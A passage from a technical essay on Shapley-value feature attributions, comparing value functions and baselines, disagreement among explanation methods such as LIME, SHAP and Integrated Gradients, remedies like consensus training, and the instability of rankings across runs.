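But the reply works only for people who keep to the narrow question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. A score of zero cannot establish this, because positive and negative contributions may cancel. In the two-feature table, changing feature 1 moves the output from 1 to 1.5 even though its score is zero, while changing feature 2, which has the higher score, does not affect the output.

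## What it means to leave a feature out

The values that an analyst substitutes for absent features can change which feature ranks first, and researchers disagree about which values she should use.

### Three value functions

Let x be the case to explain, S the set of known features and S̄ the set of absent ones. Sarpong and Commey give formulas for the three standard value functions. The conditional one averages over cases that match x on the known features:

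$$v(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

The interventional one draws the absent features from the background data:

$$v(S)=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

The single-baseline one takes them from one reference input x′:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

Other papers call the conditional version observational or on-manifold, and the interventional version marginal or off-manifold.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small example to separate the first two. Feature x<sub>1</sub> is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and x<sub>2</sub> is always a copy of it. The model returns x<sub>1</sub> and ignores x<sub>2</sub>, so f(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) = x<sub>1</sub>. For the input (1, 1), the three value functions give:

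| Value function | v, nothing known | v, x<sub>1</sub> known | v, x<sub>2</sub> known | v, both known | Score of x<sub>1</sub> | Score of x<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The conditional and interventional rows differ only when x<sub>2</sub> alone is known. Anyone who knows that x<sub>2</sub> is 1 can infer that x<sub>1</sub> is 1 too, so the conditional value rises to 1. The interventional value stays at 0.5 because x<sub>1</sub> still comes from a random case.

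Both features would score zero if the baseline were (1, 1) instead of (0, 0). Half of all cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), so the interventional scores are the average of the scores from these two baselines, (0.5, 0). In general, interventional scores are baseline scores averaged over the background data.

All three value functions appear in the 2017 SHAP paper. Lundberg and Lee approximate their conditional definition with the interventional version and then, if the model is linear, with a single baseline of the features' averages. Replacing the conditional version with the interventional one doesn't affect the scores when features are independent, but usually changes them when features are dependent. The correlated fever and cough in the earlier tree example are an exception, since they get 24 each either way.

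### Unused features and unrealistic inputs

Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. In the world, x<sub>2</sub> may give information about x<sub>1</sub>, but typing a different number into the model's x<sub>2</sub> field doesn't change the x<sub>1</sub> field. To find out what an input does, one should therefore set it and let the other inputs vary as they normally would. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this an intervention, and it leads to the interventional formula. One can make this argument without knowing what causes what in the world, because it concerns only the model's inputs and output.

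On this view, the conditional score of 0.25 for x<sub>2</sub> is a mistake. The score is still consistent with Shapley's guarantee that a feature that never makes a difference receives zero, because the guarantee is about v, and x<sub>2</sub> changes the conditional v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, worry that such scores could lead a fairness auditor to conclude that a model uses a feature it never reads. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional method gave non-zero scores to all ten.

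Critics of the interventional method object that it has to run the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a handwritten digit. The method keeps some of the digit's pixels and takes the rest from other digits, which produces images that don't look like digits. A neural network is not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, and the scores average over those outputs. Reliance on unrealistic inputs also leaves these explanations open to manipulation.

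No method can use only realistic inputs, give unused features a score of zero, and also satisfy completeness. The models f = x<sub>1</sub> and g = x<sub>2</sub> give the same output in every case that can occur, because the two features are always equal in those cases. A method that uses only realistic inputs must therefore give both models the same scores. If unused features must score zero, x<sub>2</sub> scores zero for f and x<sub>1</sub> scores zero for g, so both features score zero for both models. But completeness requires the scores to sum to 0.5. The conditional method avoids this contradiction by giving credit to unused features, and the interventional method avoids it by running the model on cases that cannot occur.

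### Experiments on correlated features

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, took the conditional definition as correct and measured how far Kernel SHAP's estimates were from the values it gives. In a linear model with three normally distributed features, Kernel SHAP was less accurate than every alternative they tried once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed features, their best method cut the average error from 1.18 to 0.20. TreeSHAP was no more accurate than Kernel SHAP.

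Janzing and colleagues ran the opposite experiment. They computed conditional and interventional scores for linear models and measured the error against w<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>j</sub> − E[x<sub>j</sub>]). The conditional scores had larger errors, but that formula is the interventional answer for a linear model. Neither experiment can settle which definition is better, because each compared the rival method's scores with values that method was not designed to compute.

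Aas and colleagues also show that the choice can matter a great deal in practice. They trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, such as average balances, and added up the scores within twelve groups of related features. For one customer, the group that lowered the predicted risk most according to Kernel SHAP raised it most according to their conditional method. They trust their own answer because of the simulations, but those assume the conditional definition, so the example doesn't show which method is right.

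Frye and colleagues offer better evidence for the conditional side, because they built their own data and so knew which features made a case an outlier. They generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features, all of them noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained a standard outlier detector, which classified every case correctly. A good explanation of an outlier should give its five largest scores to those five features. The interventional explanations failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed far less often.

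The detector was working correctly. If an analyst fills in half the readings from a case where the hidden value was different, the result really is an outlier, so the method creates the kind of anomaly it is meant to explain. Frye and colleagues could draw from the exact conditional distribution because they had written the formula for the data themselves, but analysts with real data cannot do this.

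### Estimating the conditional distribution

Sundararajan and Najmi show that the obvious way to estimate a conditional value, averaging the model's output over the training cases that match on the known features, can fail badly. Suppose every entry in an applicant's file is unique, such as an income recorded to the cent. Then she is the only case that matches on any one feature. In each ordering of the features, the first gets credit for the whole difference between her prediction and the average, and the rest get none. Averaging over all orderings therefore gives every feature the same score. A tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to cause this.

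Accepting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be. In the diabetes example, Sundararajan and Najmi found that tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations gave different scores, and they saw no clear way to choose between them. Aas and colleagues give closer cases more weight. When more than three features are known, few cases are close on all of them, so their combined method assumes a normal distribution instead. Frye and colleagues train a neural network, either to generate plausible values for the absent features or to predict v(S) directly.

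*shapr* (2025) describes an R and Python package for conditional Shapley values, and criticises the interventional version for using outputs of little practical relevance. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models already trained on many tables, which can make predictions about a new table without further training. Better estimators reduce the error in the conditional scores, but even an exact one would give x<sub>2</sub> a score of 0.25.

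Exact conditional scores can also be misleading about a feature that the model does use. Sundararajan and Najmi take the model 100x + y and three equally common cases, in which (x, y) is (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the output. Yet when x is 1, the conditional score of y is 16.1 if y is 0 and −7.9 if y is 1. This happens because x must be 1 when y is 0 but may be 0 when y is 1, and x affects the output far more than y does. The interventional scores are −0.67 and 0.33, so they at least rise with y, as the output does.

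### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue that the choice between the two versions should depend on the application. Interventional scores are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional scores are true to the data because they spread credit among features that carry the same information.

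For example, the linear model x<sub>1</sub> + 2x<sub>2</sub> + 3x<sub>3</sub> has interventional scores of 1, 2 and 3 at the input (1, 1, 1) when all three features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> have correlation r, their conditional scores are 2 + r/2 and 3 − r/2. These scores move closer together as r grows, and both equal 2.5 when the two features are identical.

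Chen and colleagues argue for the interventional version with an example from lending. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict default, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score. When they set the features to their averages one at a time, in order of rank, the predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly inevitable, because the log-odds in a logistic regression are linear, so a feature's interventional score is exactly the amount that setting it to its average would remove from the log-odds. Still, an applicant cares about how the lender's model responds, and changing a feature that the model ignores would not help her.

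They support the conditional version with a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to drugs. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes but simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise, so they knew which genes affected it. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. A biologist choosing genes for further tests does not want a gene to score zero just because the lasso kept a correlated gene instead.

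The biologist can also use a different model. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with an elastic net, a regression that keeps correlated features together. They found that this model spread the credit among those features, so interventional scores reflected the correlations better. Some apparent faults in the explanation method are therefore properties of the model.

Frye and colleagues give a more general reason to use conditional scores for learning about data. If a model predicts the true probabilities, its conditional v(S) is the best possible prediction from the features in S alone. They tested this on a survey of drug use, with a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 sets of features and used Shapley's formula to divide the gains in accuracy. The results largely agreed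 with the conditional scores of the single forest, which required no retraining.

*InstaSHAP* repeats a common complaint that baseline and interventional methods put too much emphasis on a model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data. An auditor, however, may be interested mainly in the algebra. In the moving company example, conditional SHAP gave a woman's gender a score of −0.1 although the system never read it. Chen and colleagues think such scores can be useful for revealing that a model depends on a sensitive feature indirectly, through other features, but they add that a simple analysis of correlations can do this too. An auditor who needs to know what the system reads should use interventional scores and check separately how strongly its decisions correlate with gender.

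Conditional scores also depend on which unused features the analyst includes in the explanation. If she leaves x<sub>2</sub> out of the copied-feature example, x<sub>1</sub> scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect in a linear model of mortality in 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the explanation, it received some of the credit that had gone to the other features.

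### Causal value functions

A third group wants absent features to be filled in according to causal relationships in the world. In 2020, Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values, in which setting a feature changes the features it affects but not its causes. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) writes the distribution of the absent features as p(x′<sub>S̄</sub> | do(x<sub>S</sub>)) and calls it interventional. This can be confusing because Janzing and colleagues use the same word for intervening on the model's inputs, where one input never affects another.

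In the copied-feature example, the causal version's scores depend on which feature causes the other. If x<sub>1</sub> causes x<sub>2</sub>, setting x<sub>2</sub> to 1 leaves x<sub>1</sub> random, and the scores are (0.5, 0), as in the interventional version. If x<sub>2</sub> causes x<sub>1</sub>, setting x<sub>2</sub> to 1 also sets x<sub>1</sub> to 1, and the scores are (0.25, 0.25), as in the conditional version. The data are identical in both cases, so the analyst has to learn the causal direction from another source.

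That requirement is the main obstacle. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, left causal variants out of their comparison of eight kinds of Shapley value because the assumptions behind them often do not suit fast-moving commercial systems. *cc-Shapley* (2026), however, argues that one cannot measure the joint importance of several features without causal context. Causal knowledge is necessary for learning how a disease develops, but not for learning what a lender's software does with a form.

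### Choosing a population or a baseline

Even with independent features, when the conditional and interventional versions agree, the scores depend on the population. Take the loan rule that approves only old applicants with a high income, and let p be the share of people who are old and q the share with a high income. For an approved applicant, the attributions are

$$\phi_{\text{age}}=\tfrac12(1-p)(1+q),\qquad \phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12(1-q)(1+p)$$

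When 20% of people are old and 50% have a high income, these are the earlier scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The rarer condition always ranks first, so swapping the two shares reverses the ranking even though the model and the applicant stay the same.

Sundararajan and Najmi say this violates symmetry, since the model treats both features alike and the applicant meets both conditions. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average does more to explain why the output is above average. Their reply is convincing if the question is why the output is above average. But the ranking then describes the applicant's place in a population as well as the model, so an explanation should name the population.

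Restricting the background data changes what the scores measure. If the lender compares the approved applicant only with other old people, then p is 1, age scores zero, and income receives the entire 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this effect deliberately, with a single baseline. For a refused applicant, the lender can choose a baseline that matches her on everything she cannot change, such as her age, so that only features within her control can receive a nonzero score. They concede that choosing a baseline takes effort and that sometimes no choice is compelling, in which case the lender can average over many baselines instead.

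They also prefer baselines for a theoretical reason. They prove that, for a given baseline, only one method satisfies a list of properties stated in terms of the model itself rather than v. For example, an unused feature scores zero, converting a feature from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the scores, and if the output never falls as a feature rises, that feature's score never falls either. The theorem does not determine which baseline to use.

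Sundararajan and Najmi also found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem. Adding the features in one fixed order, instead of averaging over all orders, also satisfies the SHAP paper's three properties. If a model multiplies three inputs that are all 1 in the case being explained but nearly always 0 in the population, the last feature in the order would get almost all the credit. Ruling this out requires symmetry as a separate property.

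After choosing a population, the analyst must still decide whether to take all the absent values from the same randomly chosen case or draw each one separately. Suppose the model multiplies x<sub>1</sub> by its copy x<sub>2</sub>. Using whole cases gives an average output of 0.5, while separate draws give 0.25, because the two values are then both 1 only a quarter of the time. At the input (1, 1), the scores therefore sum to 0.5 with whole cases and 0.75 with separate draws. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues treat these as two of eight separate definitions. Another draws the background only from cases with a certain output, such as approved applications. They tested all eight with the same models and data, and none was best on every measure.

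## How often methods disagree about the same prediction, and why

Two analysts who explain the same loan refusal with different methods may name different main reasons for it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) gave this problem its name in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed data scientists about it, measured how much methods disagree, and asked practitioners how they respond.

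### What practitioners count as disagreement

The 25 interviewees worked for technology and financial companies in the United States, and all regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

Most of the 25 people considered two explanations to disagree if they had different top features (usually the first five to ten), ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. But 24 thought the sizes of the scores could not be compared between methods, because LIME's are the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP's are shares of a total.

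### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the k features with the largest scores in each explanation, ignoring signs when choosing the k:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k that the two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement is the share that they have in common and in the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that they have in common and with the same sign.
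- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The remaining two measures compare how the explanations order any set of features the user chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that the explanations put in the same order.

Suppose one method ranks an applicant's features as income (+), debt (−), age (+), and another ranks them as income (+), age (−), debt (−). With k = 3, the measures are:

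| Measure | What matches | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | All three features | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Income | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Income and debt | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Income | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6(0² + 1² + 1²) / (3 × 8) | 1/2 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Income above debt, income above age | 2/3 |

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce, because even random rankings can have high feature agreement when there are few features. For the top k features in two random rankings of d features, the expected feature agreement is k/d and the expected rank agreement is 1/d. One of the study's main tests uses the top five of seven features, so the values expected by chance are 0.71 for feature agreement and 0.14 for rank agreement. Feature agreement in that test cannot fall below 0.6, because two sets of five out of seven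 must share at least three features.

### Results by dataset

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They used four datasets and, by their count, eight models, ranging from logistic regression to large neural networks.

One dataset covers 4,937 criminal defendants and the risk ratings they received from COMPAS, a commercial program that American judges use to predict reoffending. The researchers trained models to reproduce the rating from seven features. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least several defendants. Gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second.

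The patterns were similar for the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 loan applicants and 20 features, but the methods disagreed more. This is partly because two methods are less likely to rank a feature in the same position when there are more features.

For a network that sorted news articles by topic, the features were words and k was 11, a quarter of the average text's length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which is very low, although chance would give only about 0.02. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4.

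Agreement was both highest and lowest on images. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of each photograph, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The regions came from maps that outline the objects in a photograph, so there were probably few to rank, which makes agreement easier.

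An earlier study had found similar disagreement in text models. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, explained 500 predictions on each of five datasets for two kinds of network, a BiLSTM, which reads a text in sequence, and DistilBERT, a small transformer (the design behind current language models). They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A tau of zero therefore means that the methods agree on half of all pairs, as random rankings would. Some of their results were:

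| Methods | Dataset | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | Pairs of questions (Quora) | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP | Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.81 | 0.04 |

Gradient SHAP averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines. Excluding comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant, the average tau was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. This means the methods ordered about 71% of pairs the same way for the BiLSTM, but only 55% for DistilBERT.

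Later studies confirm that methods disagree, but no single method is the outlier in all of them. Krishna and colleagues found that LIME agreed most closely with the other methods. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which studied text summarisation, found that LIME agreed least, with a rank correlation of 0.15 with Gradient SHAP. For tree-based models of the German Credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that all versions of SHAP had the same top ten features and that LIME shared six of them. If the study used the original 20 features, that is little more than chance would produce, since two random top tens would share five on average.

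How the analyst encodes a feature also affects the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations before and after replacing exact values of a feature such as age with bands. Age's share of the total attribution changed 3 to 14 times more for SHAP than for LIME. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that results can also differ within one method when its settings change.

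### How people choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also surveyed 24 or 25 people online (the paper gives both numbers), roughly half from universities and half from industry. Each person saw five pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network and judged how far the two explanations in each pair agreed. They answered "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree" in 68% of cases, even though, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers had chosen for each pair of methods the defendant for whom the two rankings were most alike.

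When participants saw any disagreement, they said which explanation they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7% of the cases where it was. Many of their reasons had nothing to do with the prediction. A third concerned the method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared, and in 23% participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. In another 32%, they said that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition defeats part of the purpose of an explanation, since someone who always picks the intuitive ranking will not notice when a model relies on something unexpected.

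The study's best-known figure also comes from the survey, where 86% of responses relied on arbitrary heuristics or gave no way to decide between conflicting explanations. Only 14 people are included in this figure, all of whom said they met disagreements in their own work. Seven had a personal rule, such as choosing a favourite method or one with good software documentation, five had no way to decide, and two would measure how well each explanation matched the model. The figure is too imprecise to apply to practitioners in general, but it shows that these experienced users had no shared procedure.

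### Whether disagreement means that someone is wrong

Krishna and colleagues warn, based on their results, that practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations when they decide which models to use. They suggest that with more complex models, different methods may produce "differently false explanations". Another view is that the methods compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to rank features the same way.

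A linear model is a good test, because nothing about it is hidden. The earlier credit score rises by 4 points per thousand dollars of income and falls by 10 per late payment. For the applicant with an income of $40,000 and five late payments, the methods give:

| Method | Income | Late payments | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 4 | −10 | Late payments |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients from zero | 160 | −50 | Income |
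| SHAP, Integrated Gradients from the average applicant | −40 | −30 | Income |

The explanations disagree about which feature ranks first and whether income helped her, yet every number is correct. The gradient gives the effect of one more unit of each feature, so its ranking depends on the units. Measuring income in tens of thousands of dollars would raise income's score to 40. The second row compares her with someone who has no income and no late payments, and the third row compares her with the average applicant.

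This explains the pattern in the COMPAS results, where gradient agreed with SmoothGrad and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Sampling error is unlikely to have caused that disagreement either. With only seven features, Krishna and colleagues could run Kernel SHAP on all 128 feature subsets, and they increased the samples for the other methods until the scores stopped changing noticeably.

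It is also normal for methods to disagree when they measure the slope of a curved model at different scales. Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju (2022) treat all six methods as local function approximation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) describes local approximation as the pattern that unifies the methods. Each method approximates the model with a simpler function near the input, but they differ in what counts as near.

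Sarpong and Commey show how much this can matter with the function 1 − e<sup>−5x</sup>, which rises steeply from zero and is almost flat at x = 1. The gradient there is only 0.03, while Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives 0.99. Suppose the model also adds 0.5 times a second feature, whose value is also 1. That feature scores 0.5 with both methods, so it ranks first by gradient and second by Integrated Gradients. Differences like this become more common as models become more curved, so the fact that methods tend to disagree more about complex models is not evidence that any of them is wrong.

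### How much is due to baselines

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, repeated the COMPAS comparison and also found that the methods ranked features differently. For each feature, they then measured how the scores from two methods correlated across defendants. By this measure, the methods that go beyond plain gradients agreed well.

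Differences in baseline can explain both results. In a linear model, feature j's score is w<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>j</sub> − x′<sub>j</sub>), so changing the baseline x′ shifts everyone's score for that feature by the same amount. Each feature's scores under the two baselines still correlate perfectly across people, but the order of the features for one person can change. For example, suppose an applicant has the average income of $50,000 and five late payments. With a baseline of zeros, her income scores 200 and her late payments score −50. With the average applicant as the baseline, her income scores 0 and her late payments score −30, so the ranking by absolute score reverses.

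Koenen and Wright conclude that baselines are the main cause of the disagreement. Their simulations included no interactions or correlated features, so they cannot show this in general. *GRANITE* (2026) identifies both as sources of disagreement, because some methods give a feature full credit for its interactions while others give only partial credit, and value functions differ when features are correlated.

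Interactions between features can make methods disagree even when they use the same baseline. For the model x<sub>1</sub>²x<sub>2</sub> at the point (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives x<sub>1</sub> a score of 2/3 and x<sub>2</sub> a score of 1/3. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because neither has any effect without the other.

Sarpong and Commey go further and propose the principle that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. The path is the line along which a method such as Integrated Gradients averages, and the perturbation distribution is the way a method such as LIME alters the input. This principle is too strict. If a model adds up one function per feature, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with the same baseline always agree, so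 when they disagree, as they do for x<sub>1</sub>²x<sub>2</sub>, the analyst learns that the model contains an interaction. Methods that match in every respect should differ only through approximation error, which is a fact about the computation, not the model.

### Where some explanations must be wrong

The second view does not explain every disagreement. Koenen and Wright describe Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP as fast ways to approximate Shapley values for neural networks. For DistilBERT, the average tau between the two methods over the five datasets was only 0.09, so they agreed on the order of about 55% of word pairs. If both rankings were close to the Shapley ranking, they would also be close to each other, so at least one must be far from the Shapley ranking. Some of the difference may come from words with scores near zero, because a tiny error can change their order, but this is unlikely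 to explain such a low tau.

DeepLIFT is a likely source of error. On the SST-2 reviews, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed closely for the BiLSTM but hardly at all for DistilBERT, even though Neely and colleagues used the same baseline for every method that needed one (a padding token that stands for an empty position). Sarpong and Commey note that the mathematical link between the two methods relies on assumptions about the network and does not automatically extend to transformers.

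Someone who sees two conflicting explanations needs to find out whether they measure different things or whether one of them is a poor estimate. For tabular data, much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found arises because the methods measure different things. For transformers, poor approximation is also a serious possibility.

### Matching the settings before comparing

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for doing this:

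1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with a much larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in the first three steps matches.

The first step would catch alarming cases in which every sign reverses because one explanation is for the probability of approval and another is for the probability of denial. This could have happened with the interviewee's bankruptcy example. In the credit score table, the second step alone resolves the conflict between SHAP and gradient times input. If the analyst replaces gradient times input with Integrated Gradients and uses the average applicant as the baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give −40 and −30.

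The protocol takes extra computation and requires details that published explanations often omit. Matching two baselines also does not show which baseline the analyst should use, and that is the most important choice. Koenen and Wright warn that someone could choose a baseline to make a particular feature look more or less important. A lender could follow the whole protocol and still hide a feature's role this way.

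### Averaging the scores or dividing the cases

Another remedy is to combine several explanations into one. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention earlier work in which this improved stability and pairwise rank agreement. Averaging makes sense when the methods give noisy estimates of the same quantity, because independent errors partly cancel.

Averaging makes much less sense when the methods measure different quantities. In the credit score table, the scores are in different units, so an average of the raw numbers has no clear meaning. Averaging the ranks from the gradient, gradient times input and SHAP puts income first, because two of the three methods rank it first. Adding SmoothGrad produces a tie, although SmoothGrad gives no new information about a linear model. The combined ranking therefore depends on which methods the analyst includes. It is safer to report only the comparisons on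 which all the methods agree. In the earlier example with three features, the analyst could say that income ranks above debt and age, and leave the order of debt and age open.

*GRANITE* instead divides the cases into regions where interactions or correlations between features have as little influence as possible. If the analyst in the earlier heart disease example explains the predictions for patients with and without angina separately, the interaction between age and angina disappears, and so does the disagreement it causes. But the analyst then has two explanations instead of one, and a model with many interactions may need many regions.

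### Training models so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model itself. While training a neural network, they reward it for making two explanations of each prediction similar, as well as for making the prediction accurate. The quantity that training minimises is, in effect,

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\bigl[\mu s+(1-\mu)p\bigr]$$

Here L<sub>task</sub> is the usual prediction error, s is the Spearman correlation between the two explanations, and p is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their scores. A larger λ gives agreement more weight relative to accuracy. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement and must be a slip.)

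They trained for agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients, which are easy to include in training. On a dataset of California house prices, with λ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96% on new cases. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, also rose, from 56% to 79%.

The cost in accuracy varied by dataset. These are the test accuracies with μ at 0.75, the setting they used for most experiments:

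| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| California housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Electricity prices | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% |

The researchers consider a loss of accuracy acceptable if the network still beats a linear model, which is much easier to explain. At λ = 0.5, the housing network lost about half of its accuracy advantage over the linear model. With only the Pearson correlation in the formula (μ = 0), its accuracy fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's. On the bank data, agreement increased at λ = 0.5 with almost no loss of accuracy.

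Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether training for agreement made the explanations worse. They added random features to the data and counted how often at least one appeared among an explanation's top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% after the training. They conclude that the training did not corrupt the explanations, but for SHAP on the housing data the rate rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. That rise could reflect either of two problems, worse explanations or a network that has started to use the random features, and the test cannot distinguish them.

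The training also made the networks closer to linear, but that alone was not enough to produce the extra agreement, because another technique that made them more linear produced almost none. The credit score example suggests why, since explanations can disagree even about an exactly linear model.

Only someone who can retrain the model can use this remedy, so it doesn't help an auditor examining an existing one. It may suit a company that can accept slightly lower accuracy and wants its explanations to depend less on the choice of method. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test whether people make better judgments with the retrained models.

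### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

Some researchers have used agreement with existing methods to evaluate new ones. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights, which record how strongly a network draws on each word, are not good explanations, partly because they correlate weakly with other methods. Neely and colleagues object that this treats the other methods as a standard, even though they barely agree with one another for transformers. They add that several different rankings may reflect the model equally well, and that rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) makes the same argument.

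Methods can also agree and still be misleading. For the young applicant with a low income in the earlier loan example, taking the gradient and removing one feature at a time both assign zero relevance to age and income, although the model refused her because of those two features.

Sometimes agreement follows from the design of the methods. Gradient and SmoothGrad must agree about a linear model, so their agreement counts as one piece of evidence, not two. If a model has only one feature, all complete methods with the same reference output must give that feature the same score, so their agreement is no evidence. Consensus training also makes agreement weaker evidence, because the model has been trained to produce it.

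Agreement is most useful for showing that a conclusion does not depend on a choice that is hard to defend. If income ranks first for a refused applicant with every reasonable baseline, the lender can name it as the main reason without justifying a particular baseline.

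## Whether a ranking survives recomputation and retraining

A single method can also rank features differently each time it is run on the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant in the German Credit data whom a neural network rated a bad risk with 94% probability. One run of Kernel SHAP ranked her loan size, existing credits and loan length highest. Another run, on the same model and applicant, ranked her savings, checking account and credit history highest.

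Four things can change a ranking:

- The estimator tries only a random sample of feature sets, and a new sample gives slightly different scores.
- The values for absent features come from a random sample of background cases.
- The input changes slightly, for example because the applicant corrects her income.
- The lender retrains the model.

More computation reduces the noise from sampling feature sets and background cases, but it cannot remove the effect of a changed input or a new model, because these change the exact scores too.

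### Estimator noise

The error from sampling feature sets shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of sets sampled, so halving the error takes about four times as many sets. The error disappears if the estimator covers every possible set, which means 1,024 sets for ten features. TreeSHAP avoids sampling error for tree models.

The version of German Credit that Hwang and colleagues used has 16 features and therefore 65,536 sets of features, of which Kernel SHAP tried at most 1,024. Even with all 790 training cases as the background, so that the background could not vary, two runs on a neural network gave different top three features in roughly 9 to 13% of comparisons. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, where Kernel SHAP covered every set, the figure was zero.

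Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down a ranking one can trust the order. They explained 50 cases from each of four datasets 50 times, with the same background data each time, and estimated the distribution of each feature's score over the 50 runs. The distance between two features with distributions p and q is

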